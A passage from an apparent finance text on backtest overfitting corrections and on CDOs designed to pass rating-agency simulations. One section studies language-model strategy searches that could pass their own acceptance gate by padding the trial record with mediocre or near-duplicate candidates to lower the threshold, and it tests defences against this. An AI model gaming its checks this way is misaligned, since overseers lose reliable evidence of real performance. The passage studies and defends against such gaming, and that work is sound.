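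The probability of backtest overfitting was 0.80 for the ETF search and 0.01 for the largest search, but both winners disappointed. Gencay treats the ETF search as a success for the measure, because a high probability predicts that the winner will disappoint. Together, the two results provide little evidence of how well the measure predicts.

All five repeated searches found much the same kind of strategy, and all five strategies made money in the evaluation period, with Sharpe ratios close to the market's. A Sharpe ratio of 0.65 over four years has an interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.6, so none of these strategies could have been certified. The five results also aren't independent, because three of the strategies were nearly identical and all five ran on the same four years.

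### What the tests certified

Only buy-and-hold portfolios passed, and none of them came from a search. Over the nine-year ETF evaluation period, the S&P 500 fund SPY had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), an equal-weighted portfolio of all 39 ETFs had 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46), and a gold fund had 1.04 (0.42 to 1.62). Gencay takes this as a sign that a portfolio can pass the tests when the evidence for it is good enough.

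Whether a strategy passed depended a lot on the period. In the stock universe, SPY had a Sharpe ratio of 0.67 over four years, and its interval would include zero. Gencay calculates that it takes about 11 years of data to clearly distinguish a true ratio of 0.6 from zero. A well-known momentum strategy returned 55% in the nine-year period and still failed, with a ratio of 0.49. A portfolio with random weights returned 23% and came close to passing, with a ratio of 0.55 and an interval from −0.06 to 1.18. Failing these tests therefore doesn't show that a strategy is worthless, and in a strong enough market even a random portfolio might pass.

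### The strategy that knew tomorrow's returns

To find out whether statistical tests can catch look-ahead, Gencay planted a strategy whose signal was the next day's return. The language models had no access to this feature. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the evaluation period, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. It also passed the test for backtest overfitting.

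Both tests check for luck, but this strategy made money because the software supplied tomorrow's prices. It would have done so in any period with that leak, so more data could only have strengthened its score. A held-out period doesn't help either if it contains the same leak. Like a simulator's own error b(w), the leak doesn't average out.

A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any experienced investor suspicious, but most leaks inflate results less. The date-matched headlines in Wang's test made a losing rule look plausibly profitable. Henry Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, found a similar leak while testing 138 rules for betting on the price of bitcoin. The only rule that passed used trading volume from the same period it was predicting.

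Gencay's solution is to keep such features off the menu. This works for leaks the builder knows about, but it can't remove what the language models learned in training about which strategies did well after 2017. That knowledge could only have helped them, so it doesn't explain why their strategies failed, but it would have made a passing strategy harder to trust.

### How many trials a search contains

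The formula for the expected best result assumes N independent trials, but real trials are seldom independent. Two momentum rules that look back 250 and 260 days will have almost the same returns, so trying both is only slightly more likely to produce a good result by luck than trying one. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) treats this as the main practical difficulty with the deflated ratio, because the calculation requires the number of independent trials and the variance of their results, and independence is hard to establish.

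In Gencay's largest search, the 99 valid strategies used only 22 different combinations of features. Gencay counted every trial, including duplicates, and acknowledges that this makes the test harder for the agent to pass. With 22 independent trials and the same spread of Sharpe ratios, the threshold would fall from 1.21 to about 0.93 and the deflated ratio would rise from 0.86 to about 0.96, just above the usual standard. The strategy would still have failed on its evaluation-period results, but whether it passes in the design period depends on how one counts the trials.

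The usual remedy is to group similar trials and count the groups. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine groups. The strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months, the threshold was 0.11, and the deflated ratio was 0.40. If all 2,304 trials had been independent, with the same variance, the threshold would have been about 0.25 and the deflated ratio about 0.02. The study describes its 0.40 as a 40% chance that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero, which is the misreading described earlier. Using zero as the benchmark instead of the threshold gives about 0.88.

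To address the counting problem, López de Prado argues that researchers should disclose the results they discarded, so that readers can judge how similar the trials were. His argument is summarized in AQR's *Machine Learning* collection. Zhang's software filters out near-copies of a strategy before testing, so that 50 trials test 50 reasonably different ideas.

Disclosure covers only the trials that someone recorded. Gencay also tested his own trend-following system for gold and counted it as a single trial because he had fixed its rules in advance. But he developed the system during the test's design period, and the record leaves out any other versions he tried. Counted as one trial, the system had a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of 0.85. It lost 13% over the next nine years, while gold gained 257%.

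The same question applies to language models. When a model suggests a momentum or low-volatility strategy, it draws on decades of published research, and journals mostly publish strategies that worked. The trials behind that research are also part of the search, but no software recorded them.

A strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio also depends on which search the strategy is assigned to. An equal-weight portfolio of all the stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15 in Gencay's design period. Its deflated ratio was 0.97 when Gencay corrected for a search of nine trials and 0.45 for the search of 102. Gencay points out that nobody had to search for this portfolio, so a fair figure would be 0.99, its score as a single trial.

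### Harvey and Liu's haircut

Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, propose a correction that reports a lower Sharpe ratio instead of a probability. Investors often cut a backtested ratio in half as a rule of thumb, and Harvey and Liu calculate how large the cut should be:

1. Multiply the annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years to get a t-statistic, and find its p-value p, the chance of a result at least that far from zero without skill.
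2. Calculate the chance that at least one of N independent tests would do as well: 1 − (1 − p)^N.
3. Find the Sharpe ratio that would have this larger p-value if it came from a single test.

In their example, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years and a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, a haircut of almost 60%. Over the same 20 years and with the same 200 tests, a ratio of 0.5 would shrink to almost nothing, while a ratio of 1.0 would fall to about 0.7. Halving every ratio would therefore reduce those of weak strategies too little and those of strong strategies too much.

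Harvey and Liu also offer three methods for correlated tests. Two of them, Bonferroni and Holm, limit the chance of making even one false discovery. The third, BHY, limits the expected share of discoveries that are false, which may suit a firm that runs many strategies and can tolerate a few bad ones. In an example with six strategies, five are significant at the 5% level before correction. Bonferroni keeps one of them, Holm keeps two and BHY keeps four.

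The haircut and the deflated ratio can disagree. The strategy in the worked example, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.8 over five years and 100 trials, passes comfortably under Harvey and Liu's simple method, with a corrected p-value of about 0.006 and a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 after the haircut. The same strategy fails under the deflated ratio, which is 0.88.

The two methods disagree because they test different things. Harvey and Liu test whether luck alone could have produced the best result. The deflated ratio tests whether the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is higher than the best that luck would be expected to produce, which is a much stricter test. It allows for luck once in setting the threshold and again in measuring how far the strategy is above it. If a search tried 100 independent strategies with no skill, the best would reach a deflated ratio of 0.95 only about 0.15% of the time, rather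 than the 5% a reader might expect from that cutoff. Anyone who uses 0.95 as a cutoff will approve very few lucky strategies but will also reject many good ones.

The two methods give different results for Gencay's best strategy. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.69 has a corrected p-value of about 0.016 after 102 trials, so it would have been significant under Harvey and Liu's simple method, which would have cut the ratio to about 1.1. The ratio was only 0.18 in the evaluation period, which favours the stricter test. But the interval ran from −0.80 to 1.14, so this result doesn't quite rule out 1.1.

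Harvey and Liu's method also requires the number of tests, and they admit that choosing it takes some judgment. They count at least 316 factors that researchers have proposed to explain stock returns, and there could be thousands more that nobody published.

### Keeping some data sealed

Another way to handle a large search is to test its winner on data that the search never used. If only one strategy reaches this final test, its result needs no correction for the number of trials. In Zhang's system, the final data can be opened only once per campaign. One of his language-model searches found a rule for selling insurance against same-day falls in the Nasdaq-100 index. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the first period and 3.34 in the second, but only 0.26 in the final data, and the system rejected it.

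Bailey and colleagues (2014) are sceptical of held-out data. Researchers usually know what markets did in the held-out period, and may design strategies around it without meaning to. The held-out period also tends to be short. Zhang's sealed data covered about six months, over which a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. The drop to 0.26 is a good reason not to trade the rule, but it is too noisy to show the rule had no value.

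In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) used both sealed data and the deflated ratio. They tested whether models that read company news could predict stock returns, fixed their strategies in advance, and opened the 2026 data once. No strategy survived trading costs and the deflated ratio. They set the ratio's threshold from the number of variants evaluated throughout the study, which was stricter than necessary. Luck in the earlier search could not have carried over to data the search never used, so correcting for the number of strategies that reached the final test would have been enough.

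The better evidence in that study is a direct comparison of the periods. The correlation between the study's own model's predictions and the day's returns fell from 0.065 in the last period before the test to 0.020 in the test. Some conditions selected on the earlier data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 on that data but failed on the sealed data.

A low deflated ratio can also be a warning before anyone looks at new data. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applied the measure to the best of 901 versions of a rule that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. That version had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.28 and a deflated ratio of 0.42. Adjusting for non-normal returns changed the Sharpe ratio by 0.001, so almost all of the correction came from the number of trials.

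### Market luck that all the trials share

The threshold accounts for luck that differs between trials, but it is based on the assumption that trials without skill have an average Sharpe ratio of zero, which is false in a rising market. Suppose an agent tests 100 slight variations on holding the stock market, over five years in which the market has a Sharpe ratio of 1.15. If the trials' ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best will have a ratio of about 1.4 and the threshold will be only 0.25. The deflated ratio is then above 0.99, even though the strategy made money only because the market rose and the search added nothing.

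Zhang ran into this problem twice. An S&P 500 options strategy passed every check in its second period with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit came from the rise in the index, and the rest wasn't clearly above zero. In another search, which covered 232 simple rules, the four that passed the first period included buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise. Both passed because almost any buying rule had worked. Zhang now removes the market's contribution before judging strategies like the first, much as Wang does with exposures.

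The block-splitting procedure doesn't solve this either, since it rearranges a single history and tests every trial on the same market. Bailey and colleagues consider testing strategies on simulated prices instead, which would give many outcomes rather than one. They object that the simulation model could itself be overfitted or could omit important market features.

These corrections can't be used to grade a single decision. A couple choosing how much of its savings to put in stocks has no list of trials and no record of returns from the choice, so there is no ratio to deflate. The choice can be graded on simulated lifetimes, but applying the deflated Sharpe ratio to the simulated returns wouldn't make the grade more reliable, because with enough simulated years even an advantage created by the simulator's errors would pass the test.

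## When the overfitting correction becomes the target of the search

The corrections in the previous section come after the search. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) moves one of them into the search. After every trial, its software recalculates the threshold behind the deflated Sharpe ratio, which is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone after that many trials, and accepts a strategy only if the strategy's Sharpe ratio is higher. The search can then get a strategy accepted either by finding a better one or by lowering the threshold, which only requires adding mediocre strategies.

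### Why a mediocre trial lowers the threshold

The threshold is the product of two factors:

threshold = √V × K(N)

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the trials so far, and K(N) is the average best of N random draws, measured in standard deviations (2.53 for 100 trials). Suppose the search adds a trial whose Sharpe ratio is exactly the average of the others. The sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the variance formula now divides it by N instead of N − 1, so √V shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2N). K(N) grows roughly in line with √(2 ln N), so the extra trial raises it by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N). The combined effect is

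change in ln(threshold) ≈ −(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative whenever N is at least 3. Gençay calls the effect variance dilution.

In the worked example from the previous section, 100 trials had Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a threshold of 1.265. One more trial at the average lowers the standard deviation to 0.4975 and raises K from 2.531 to 2.534, so the threshold falls to 1.261. These small reductions add up. Suppose the search accepted a strategy with a ratio of 1.20 earlier, when the threshold was lower. That strategy would now fail the final check, which the software makes when the search ends. Sixteen more average trials would bring the threshold below 1.20, and the strategy would pass with no new evidence in its favour.

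With 100 trials on record, a new trial lowers the threshold if its ratio is within about 0.85 standard deviations of the average. If the ratios are normally distributed, about 60% of trials in an honest search fall in that range. The other 40% raise the threshold by more than these lower it, so it still tends to rise.

### Fifty-three searches

Gençay used the same strategy-building software as in the earlier study. After each backtest, a critic uses the results to steer the language model's next proposal. He ran 53 searches, 40 with GPT-4.1 and 13 with Claude Sonnet 5, and most had about 100 candidates. Before the first run, he fixed the settings, comparisons and measures of success in a dated document and wrote automated tests to catch departures from it. His main measure, the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio in the held-out evaluation period, doesn't depend on the threshold.

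Thirty-seven of the searches were gated, meaning that a strategy had to clear the threshold to be certified. The other 16 reported their best strategy, with no threshold to clear. Where a gated search certified nothing, the table shows the later performance of the strategy it would otherwise have reported.

| Searches | Ungated: number | Ungated: median later Sharpe ratio | Gated: number | Gated: certified | Gated: median later Sharpe ratio |
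|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks, GPT-4.1 | 5 | −0.22 | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| US stocks, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0.38 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| ETFs, GPT-4.1 | 3 | −0.13 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| US stocks with company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.77 | 3 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Variations in stopping rule and feedback | – | – | 21 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.76 |

He added the searches with company accounts after fixing the rest of the design, and treats them as exploratory. Across all the searches, 36 of the 37 gated ones certified no strategy, while all 16 ungated ones reported a strategy. The 95% interval for the later Sharpe ratio included zero in every search.

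An ungated search always reports its best strategy, so the contrast between the two groups is less informative than the fact that only one of the 37 gated searches certified anything. That is fewer than we would expect from luck alone. The gate requires a strategy's Sharpe ratio to exceed the average best ratio from N trials with no skill, which is equivalent to requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.5 rather than the usual 0.95. If the trials were independent and their ratios were normally distributed around zero, the best one would clear that threshold in about 43% of searches. The gap between 43% and one in 37 is large, even though the searches share data and starting points and so are not independent tests. The main reason is probably that the trials within each search were very similar.

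A gate that rejects nearly everything could also be rejecting good strategies. Gençay acknowledges that he didn't plant any strategy with a real edge, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens. It could happen often, since with five years of data and a threshold of 1.2, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.8 would be rejected about 80% of the time. Results from the evaluation period are too imprecise to show whether the rejected strategies were good, because the intervals around the Sharpe ratios typically extend 0.9 on either side. In one group of three gated searches, the rejected strategies had a median ratio of 0.76 in the evaluation period, slightly above the S&P 500 fund's 0.67 over the same years. The one certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Gençay takes this single pass as a sign that the gate can separate strong records from weak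 ones, but one case is weak evidence. One person built the system, designed the study and ran it, and a different search system might behave differently.

The threshold can also be used to decide when to stop a search. In three of the searches, the software stopped once the threshold had been at or above the best ratio for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80, and their strategies' later performance was not clearly different from that of the full searches. But the rule is sensitive to its setting. When Gençay replayed the recorded searches with a limit of two trials, the median search ended after a single new candidate. Stopping that early is worthwhile only if further trials would not have found a better strategy, and the study could not check this because none of its searches had a known good strategy to find.

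### A scripted flood and a model that could see the threshold

To test dilution directly, Gençay replayed the recorded trials of 12 searches and had a script insert 30 near-average trials at the thirtieth trial. The script used near-copies because the software rejects exact duplicates. The threshold fell in every search that was still running, by a median of 0.18. The formula predicts a similar drop. If the first 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.5, adding 30 exactly average ones lowers the threshold from 1.04 to 0.82. In four of the 12 searches, a strategy passed the gate after the insertion. No language model took part in this test, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a model would add such trials to the record. With the early-stopping rule switched on, every search ended before the thirtieth trial, so the script inserted nothing.

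The evidence that a model responds to the incentive is much weaker. In some searches the critic saw only the usual backtest results, and in others it also saw the current threshold and how each candidate compared with it. Gençay predicted in advance that the effect of seeing the threshold would depend on whether the threshold could fall. He then measured the share of near-duplicates, which he defined as candidates whose returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier trial. These are the medians for GPT-4.1, with three searches per row:

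| What the critic saw | Could the threshold fall? | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest results | Yes | 65% |
| Backtest results and the threshold | Yes | 69% |
| Backtest results and the threshold | No | 64% |
| Only whether a candidate beat the best ratio by at least 0.10 | Yes | 64% |

The differences go in the direction he expected, but they are too small to mean much. Even if every candidate were independent, a comparison between two sets of three 100-candidate searches would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is the size of the main difference. That difference disappears at a near-duplicate cutoff of 0.90 and shrinks to 1 point at 0.99. Claude Sonnet 5 produced only 44% near-duplicates under the third row's conditions, so the choice of model mattered far more than what the critic saw.

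The share of near-duplicates is also an indirect measure of dilution. A near-copy of an average strategy lowers the threshold, but a near-copy of the best strategy tends to raise it, because its ratio is far above the average. A search that only refined its best idea would produce many near-duplicates without dilution. A better measure would be the share of candidates that lowered the threshold when the software added them to the record.

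### Two defences and their costs

Gençay's first defence is a minimum value for V. He set it at 0.12, the tenth percentile of the variances recorded during eight earlier searches, so the threshold cannot fall below 0.88 once there are 100 trials. In the scripted test, this floor reduced the median fall from 0.18 to 0.05. Its main weakness is that the right value depends on the earlier searches. The choice made little difference in this study, since the floor affected only 5 of the 37 gated searches and raising it to about 0.19 would not have changed any verdict.

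The other defence is to keep the threshold at the highest value it has reached, so that the flood cannot lower it. With either defence, a strategy passed after the flood in one of the 12 searches, compared with four when there was no defence.

A threshold that can't fall has its own drawback, because one freak result raises it for the rest of the search. Suppose the 100 trials in the worked example average zero, and the next candidate trades so often that trading costs give it a Sharpe ratio of −4. The threshold jumps from 1.27 to 1.61 and stays there, although a terrible strategy is almost no evidence of how lucky the best one was. Extreme ratios were already a problem in the earlier study, where Gençay left the planted strategy that used the next day's returns out of the trial record so that it wouldn't distort the threshold. The rule also discourages exploration once a search has an accepted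 strategy, because an unusual candidate might permanently raise a threshold that a dull one would leave unchanged.

Dehkordi and colleagues used a version of the threshold that can't be diluted, though for an unrelated reason. Most of their trials measured things other than Sharpe ratios, so they had no spread of ratios to use. They calculated V from the length of the record instead:

V = (1 + SR²/2) / (T − 1)

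SR is the daily Sharpe ratio of the strategy under test and T is the number of days. Mediocre trials don't affect this V, so every extra trial raises the threshold. With five years of data and 100 trials, the annual threshold is 1.13, which is higher than the threshold can go under Gençay's floor. The threshold is very high when the record is short. With 545 trials and 139 days of data, it was 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 annualized, far above the Sharpe ratio of any strategy tested.

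None of these defences corrects for market luck that all the trials share. In the previous section's example of 100 slight variations on holding the stock market, Gençay's floor would raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.88, and the formula based on the length of the record would raise it to 1.13. The best variation, at about 1.4, would still pass. Preventing the threshold from falling wouldn't help, since it would have been low from the start.

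### Why a live correction for correlated trials makes matters worse

Gençay estimates that 100 trials in his searches amounted to only 6 to 8 effectively independent streams of returns. There are several ways to calculate an effective number of trials. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, uses

effective number = N² / (sum of the squares of all the entries in the trials' correlation matrix)

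The effective number of trials is N if all N trials are uncorrelated, but only 10 if a search runs ten unrelated strategies ten times each. Nikolopoulos argues that the best result of a search without skill depends on this number rather than on the nominal count, although he limits the claim to certain patterns of correlation. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) also uses an effective number based on eigenvalues in the deflated Sharpe ratio, so that near-identical settings of a rule don't count as separate trials.

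The effective number of 6 to 8 independent trials helps explain why so few of Gençay's searches led to a certified result. The best of seven independent draws is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the software set the threshold at 2.5, as if there had been 100 draws. Gençay estimates that using an effective number would lower the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36. A measure based on the average correlation between trials gives a larger effective number for the full-length searches, between 10 and 32.

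The low figure also suggests that the models mostly proposed variations on a few ideas, so 100 backtests explored far fewer than 100 distinct ideas. Some of the similarity may come from the market, however, because two quite different strategies will have highly correlated returns if both mostly hold stocks. Gençay's count of distinct hypotheses, which is based on the strategies rather than their returns, is higher, at 22 to 44 per full-length search.

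It may seem natural to use the effective number inside the search as well, but that would make the threshold easier to manipulate. Suppose a search has run 100 independent trials with a standard deviation of 0.5, and then adds 30 almost exact copies of one average strategy:

| | Before the copies | After the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ratios | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Nominal number of trials | 100 | 130 |
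| Effective number of trials | 100 | 16 |
| Threshold using the nominal number | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| Threshold using the effective number | 1.27 | 0.79 |

The nominal number of trials grows during the search and partly offsets the shrinking variance, whereas the effective number falls along with the variance. Gençay therefore uses the nominal number during the search and calculates the effective number only afterwards, when it can no longer affect the search.

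The problem comes from correcting the count without correcting the variance. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, correct both by counting groups of similar trials and taking the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those groups. In the example above, the 30 copies would join the group of the strategy they imitate and leave the threshold almost unchanged. Gençay didn't test a live threshold of this kind. Such a threshold would resist simple copying, but a search could still dilute it with average strategies different enough to form separate groups.

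### Restricting what the search can see

Gençay's gate controls which strategies the search can report, but with the usual feedback the search still receives the exact backtest result of every candidate and can keep fitting its strategies to the same five years. Two older methods restrict this information instead. They come from machine learning, where researchers often test many models on the same held-out data.

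*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout. The researcher submits a model, and an algorithm compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, the algorithm returns only the training figure. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. It stops answering after returning a fixed number of held-out figures. One experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, all with random labels. A researcher who used the ordinary held-out data both to choose 500 variables and to test the resulting model would have reported over 63% accuracy when the true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout prevented this error.

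Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar method for public leaderboards in prediction competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This protects against a simple attack on leaderboards that show every score. A competitor submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the ones that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guesses score well on the leaderboard's examples but no better than chance on any others. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, this attack badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard but had only a small effect on the Ladder.

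These methods don't need a count of trials or an estimate of how similar the trials are, so padding the record achieves nothing. But their guarantees assume independent observations from a fixed distribution, which market returns are not. They also need a lot of data to detect small effects. Dwork and colleagues used a tolerance of 4 percentage points of accuracy in their experiment, but a rule that correctly predicts the direction of a stock's daily return 52% of the time can be valuable, and its advantage over chance is only 2 points. Over five years, or 1,260 trading days, the standard error of such a rule's accuracy is about 1.4 points, so with a much smaller tolerance the methods would mostly respond to noise.

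## Credit pools built to pass a rating agency's simulation

In Gençay's scripted flood, a search could lower its own threshold, but no money depended on the result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investment banks designed securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) to pass simulated grading by the three main credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The banks could run much of the grading software themselves. If a security received the top rating, AAA, investors whose rules allow only very safe bonds could buy it, and a bank could hold half as much capital against it as against other investment-grade bonds. By mid-2007, about 37,000 structured securities in the US had this rating, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009). Over the next two years, the agencies downgraded a large share of them.

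### Dividing a pool into tranches

To create a CDO, a bank puts loans or bonds into a separate company, which pays for them by selling tranches, which are claims on the pool with different priorities. Losses hit the junior tranche first and reach the senior tranche only after wiping out every tranche below it.

Coval and colleagues start with a pool of two $1 bonds, each with a 10% chance of default and no recovery. The junior tranche absorbs the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the chance of failure is 19% for the junior tranche and 1% for the senior. If the bonds always default together, it is 10% for each tranche. The safety of the senior tranche therefore depends on the correlation between defaults, which an agency can ignore when it rates a single bond.

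A bank can repeat the process by pooling tranches from several CDOs to make a CDO-squared. Suppose two junior tranches, each with a 19% chance of failing, come from separate two-bond pools. If the pools are independent, a new senior tranche backed by both has a 3.6% chance of failing, which is again safer than the original bonds.

### From simulated defaults to a rating

By 2004 all three agencies used Monte Carlo simulation for at least some CDOs. Fender and Kiff (2004), in *CDO rating methodology*, describe the common approach:

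1. Assign each bond a default probability based on its own rating, and each pair of bonds a correlation based on their industries and, in some models, regions.
2. Draw a normally distributed random number for each bond, with the chosen correlations. A bond with a 5% default probability defaults if its number is below −1.645.
3. Add up the losses on the defaulted bonds, after recoveries, to get the pool loss L.
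4. Calculate the loss on each tranche as min(max(L − a, 0), d − a), where a is the pool loss at which the tranche starts to suffer and d is the loss that wipes it out.
5. Repeat many times to estimate each tranche's default probability and average loss.
6. Compare the result with a table based on the history of corporate bonds, and read off the rating.

S&P and Fitch based their ratings on the default probability, and Moody's on the average loss. Fitch's limit for a AAA tranche was a default probability of 0.08% over seven years (Griffin and Tang, 2009, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*). If the simulated losses had only a 0.08% chance of exceeding 30% of the pool, the model allowed a AAA tranche of up to 70% of the pool. The bank also had to show that the tranche could survive such losses under various assumptions about interest rates and the timing of defaults. A committee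 then set the final rating and could depart from the model's result.

Moody's also had an older method that needed no simulation. It replaced the pool with a smaller number of identical, independent bonds and applied the binomial formula. A pool of 60 correlated bonds might be treated as 30 independent ones. Fender and Kiff found that this method understated the losses on senior tranches when defaults were correlated, although Moody's compensated by raising the assumed default probability by up to 50%.

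### What small errors do to each tranche

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its value if it did. Each pool had a junior tranche that took losses up to 6% of the pool, a mezzanine tranche that took the next 6%, and a senior tranche that took the rest. They then built a CDO-squared from the 40 mezzanine tranches, divided it the same way, and changed one input at a time. The ratings below omit pluses and minuses.

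| Tranche | Original inputs | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| CDO senior | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B | C |
| CDO-squared senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% would lower the bonds' rating only slightly, but it would affect the tranches more because they depend on the tail of the distribution. The mezzanine tranche of a single pool fails if 13 or more of the 100 bonds default. Its chance of failing is 2.07% with the original inputs and, in the standard form of the model, about 11% with the higher default probability. The CDO-squared magnifies this change further.

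A higher correlation leaves the pool's expected loss unchanged but moves some of it from the junior tranche to the senior ones. Very few defaults and very many defaults both become more likely, which helps the junior tranche and hurts the senior ones.

A downgrade can also exaggerate the expected loss. When the default probability doubles to 10%, the senior tranche of a single pool drops from AAA to A, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%. The CDO-squared mezzanine tranche was also rated AAA, so investors who relied on the rating alone could not distinguish it from the senior tranche, but its expected payoff falls by half.

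The example may be even more sensitive than it looks. Coval and colleagues give the original correlation between bonds in a pool as 0.20. In the standard model, where one common factor drives all the bonds, that correlation gives the mezzanine tranche a default probability of about 9%. The published figure is 2.07%, which a correlation of 0.04 reproduces. They may have set each bond's correlation with the common factor to 0.20, which makes the correlation between two bonds 0.20 squared, or 0.04. With a correlation of 0.20 between bonds, the senior tranche would have a default probability of about 1.3%, more than ten times the limit for AAA.

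### Choosing assets that the model underprices

Arrangers, the bankers who put CDOs together, had free access to the agencies' software. Fitch's model, for example, could be downloaded as a spreadsheet. Griffin and Tang explain that arrangers often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating and could change a deal's whole structure until it closed.

Suppose an arranger has 20 candidate pools, and the model gives each a default probability of 5%. The true probabilities differ from 5% by independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Riskier bonds pay higher yields, so the arranger can guess which pools are riskier than the model estimates. The riskiest of the 20 has a true default probability of 6.9% on average, which is most of the way from 5% to the 7.5% that lowers the CDO-squared mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB.

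This can happen even if the arranger knows nothing about the model's errors. A bank that looks for the highest yield at a given rating will choose the same pool, much as a trained policy can learn to exploit its simulator's errors without anyone intending it.

Some evidence points to this kind of selection. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites a 2011 finding by Faltin-Traeger and Mayer that the mortgage-backed securities in CDOs did worse than other mortgage-backed securities. Moody's figures in Coval and colleagues also show that CDOs backed by other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006, a shift towards the structure in which errors matter most. Neither fact shows that arrangers set out to exploit the models. Mortgage lending was growing rapidly, and CDOs may have ended up with the weaker securities because other investors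 did not want them.

### Choosing the most favourable agency

An arranger could also keep the same assets and look for a more lenient rating agency. Fender and Kiff calculated the expected loss on one senior tranche under approximations of the agencies' correlation assumptions. The $600 million pool consisted of 60 identical bonds, and junior tranches absorbed the first $25 million of losses.

| Assumptions | Expected loss on the senior tranche |
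|---|---|
| S&P | 0.053% |
| Moody's simulation | 0.057% |
| Moody's older method | 0.093% |
| Fitch | 0.288% |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest. With $50 million of protection, S&P's correlations gave an expected loss that would earn AAA on a common scale, and Fitch's gave one that would earn BBB+. These comparisons leave out the agencies' other adjustments, so they don't show what ratings the agencies would have issued.

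A tranche's rating also depended on whether the agency used default probability or expected loss. In another example with the same pool, a senior tranche of $522 million qualified for AAA on expected loss but only for A on default probability, because it would lose very little in the rare cases when it defaulted. To reach AAA on default probability, Fender and Kiff had to cut it to $490 million. An arranger who picked an agency that rated by expected loss could therefore sell $32 million more AAA debt from the same bonds. Thin tranches got a better rating on default probability, because a single default could wipe out the whole tranche, which made its expected loss almost as high as its default probability.

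Fender and Kiff saw little sign that arrangers were using these differences. When several agencies rated the same tranche, their ratings differed by an average of 0.15 notches or less, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from AA to AA−. But an arranger could reject a low rating before publication, so the published ratings understate the disagreement.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in data on 2,790 CDOs that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors accepted lower yields for the second rating. If arrangers had simply collected the best honest ratings, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, since two agencies had independently approved them.

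The two agencies' models also don't easily explain why their ratings agreed so often. Griffin and colleagues obtained both agencies' inputs for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30% on average and their correlations by 57%. In a common model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% of the capital.

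Griffin and colleagues attribute this to "catering", in which an agency relaxes its standards to match a competitor. When Moody's assumptions supported an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P on average approved an AAA tranche 7% larger than its own model supported. In the opposite case, Moody's exceeded its model by about 3.5%. Two former Moody's managers told the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that bankers could threaten to take a deal elsewhere, so competition could affect a rating even if the arranger didn't switch agencies. One of them recalled refusing a questionable deal, after which the banker hired another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

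### Overriding the model

Griffin and Tang measured how far ratings departed from the model for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Their data came from one large agency, which the later study identifies as S&P. They also wrote a simple simulation that used average inputs for each pool. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's, so the agency's model was fairly conventional.

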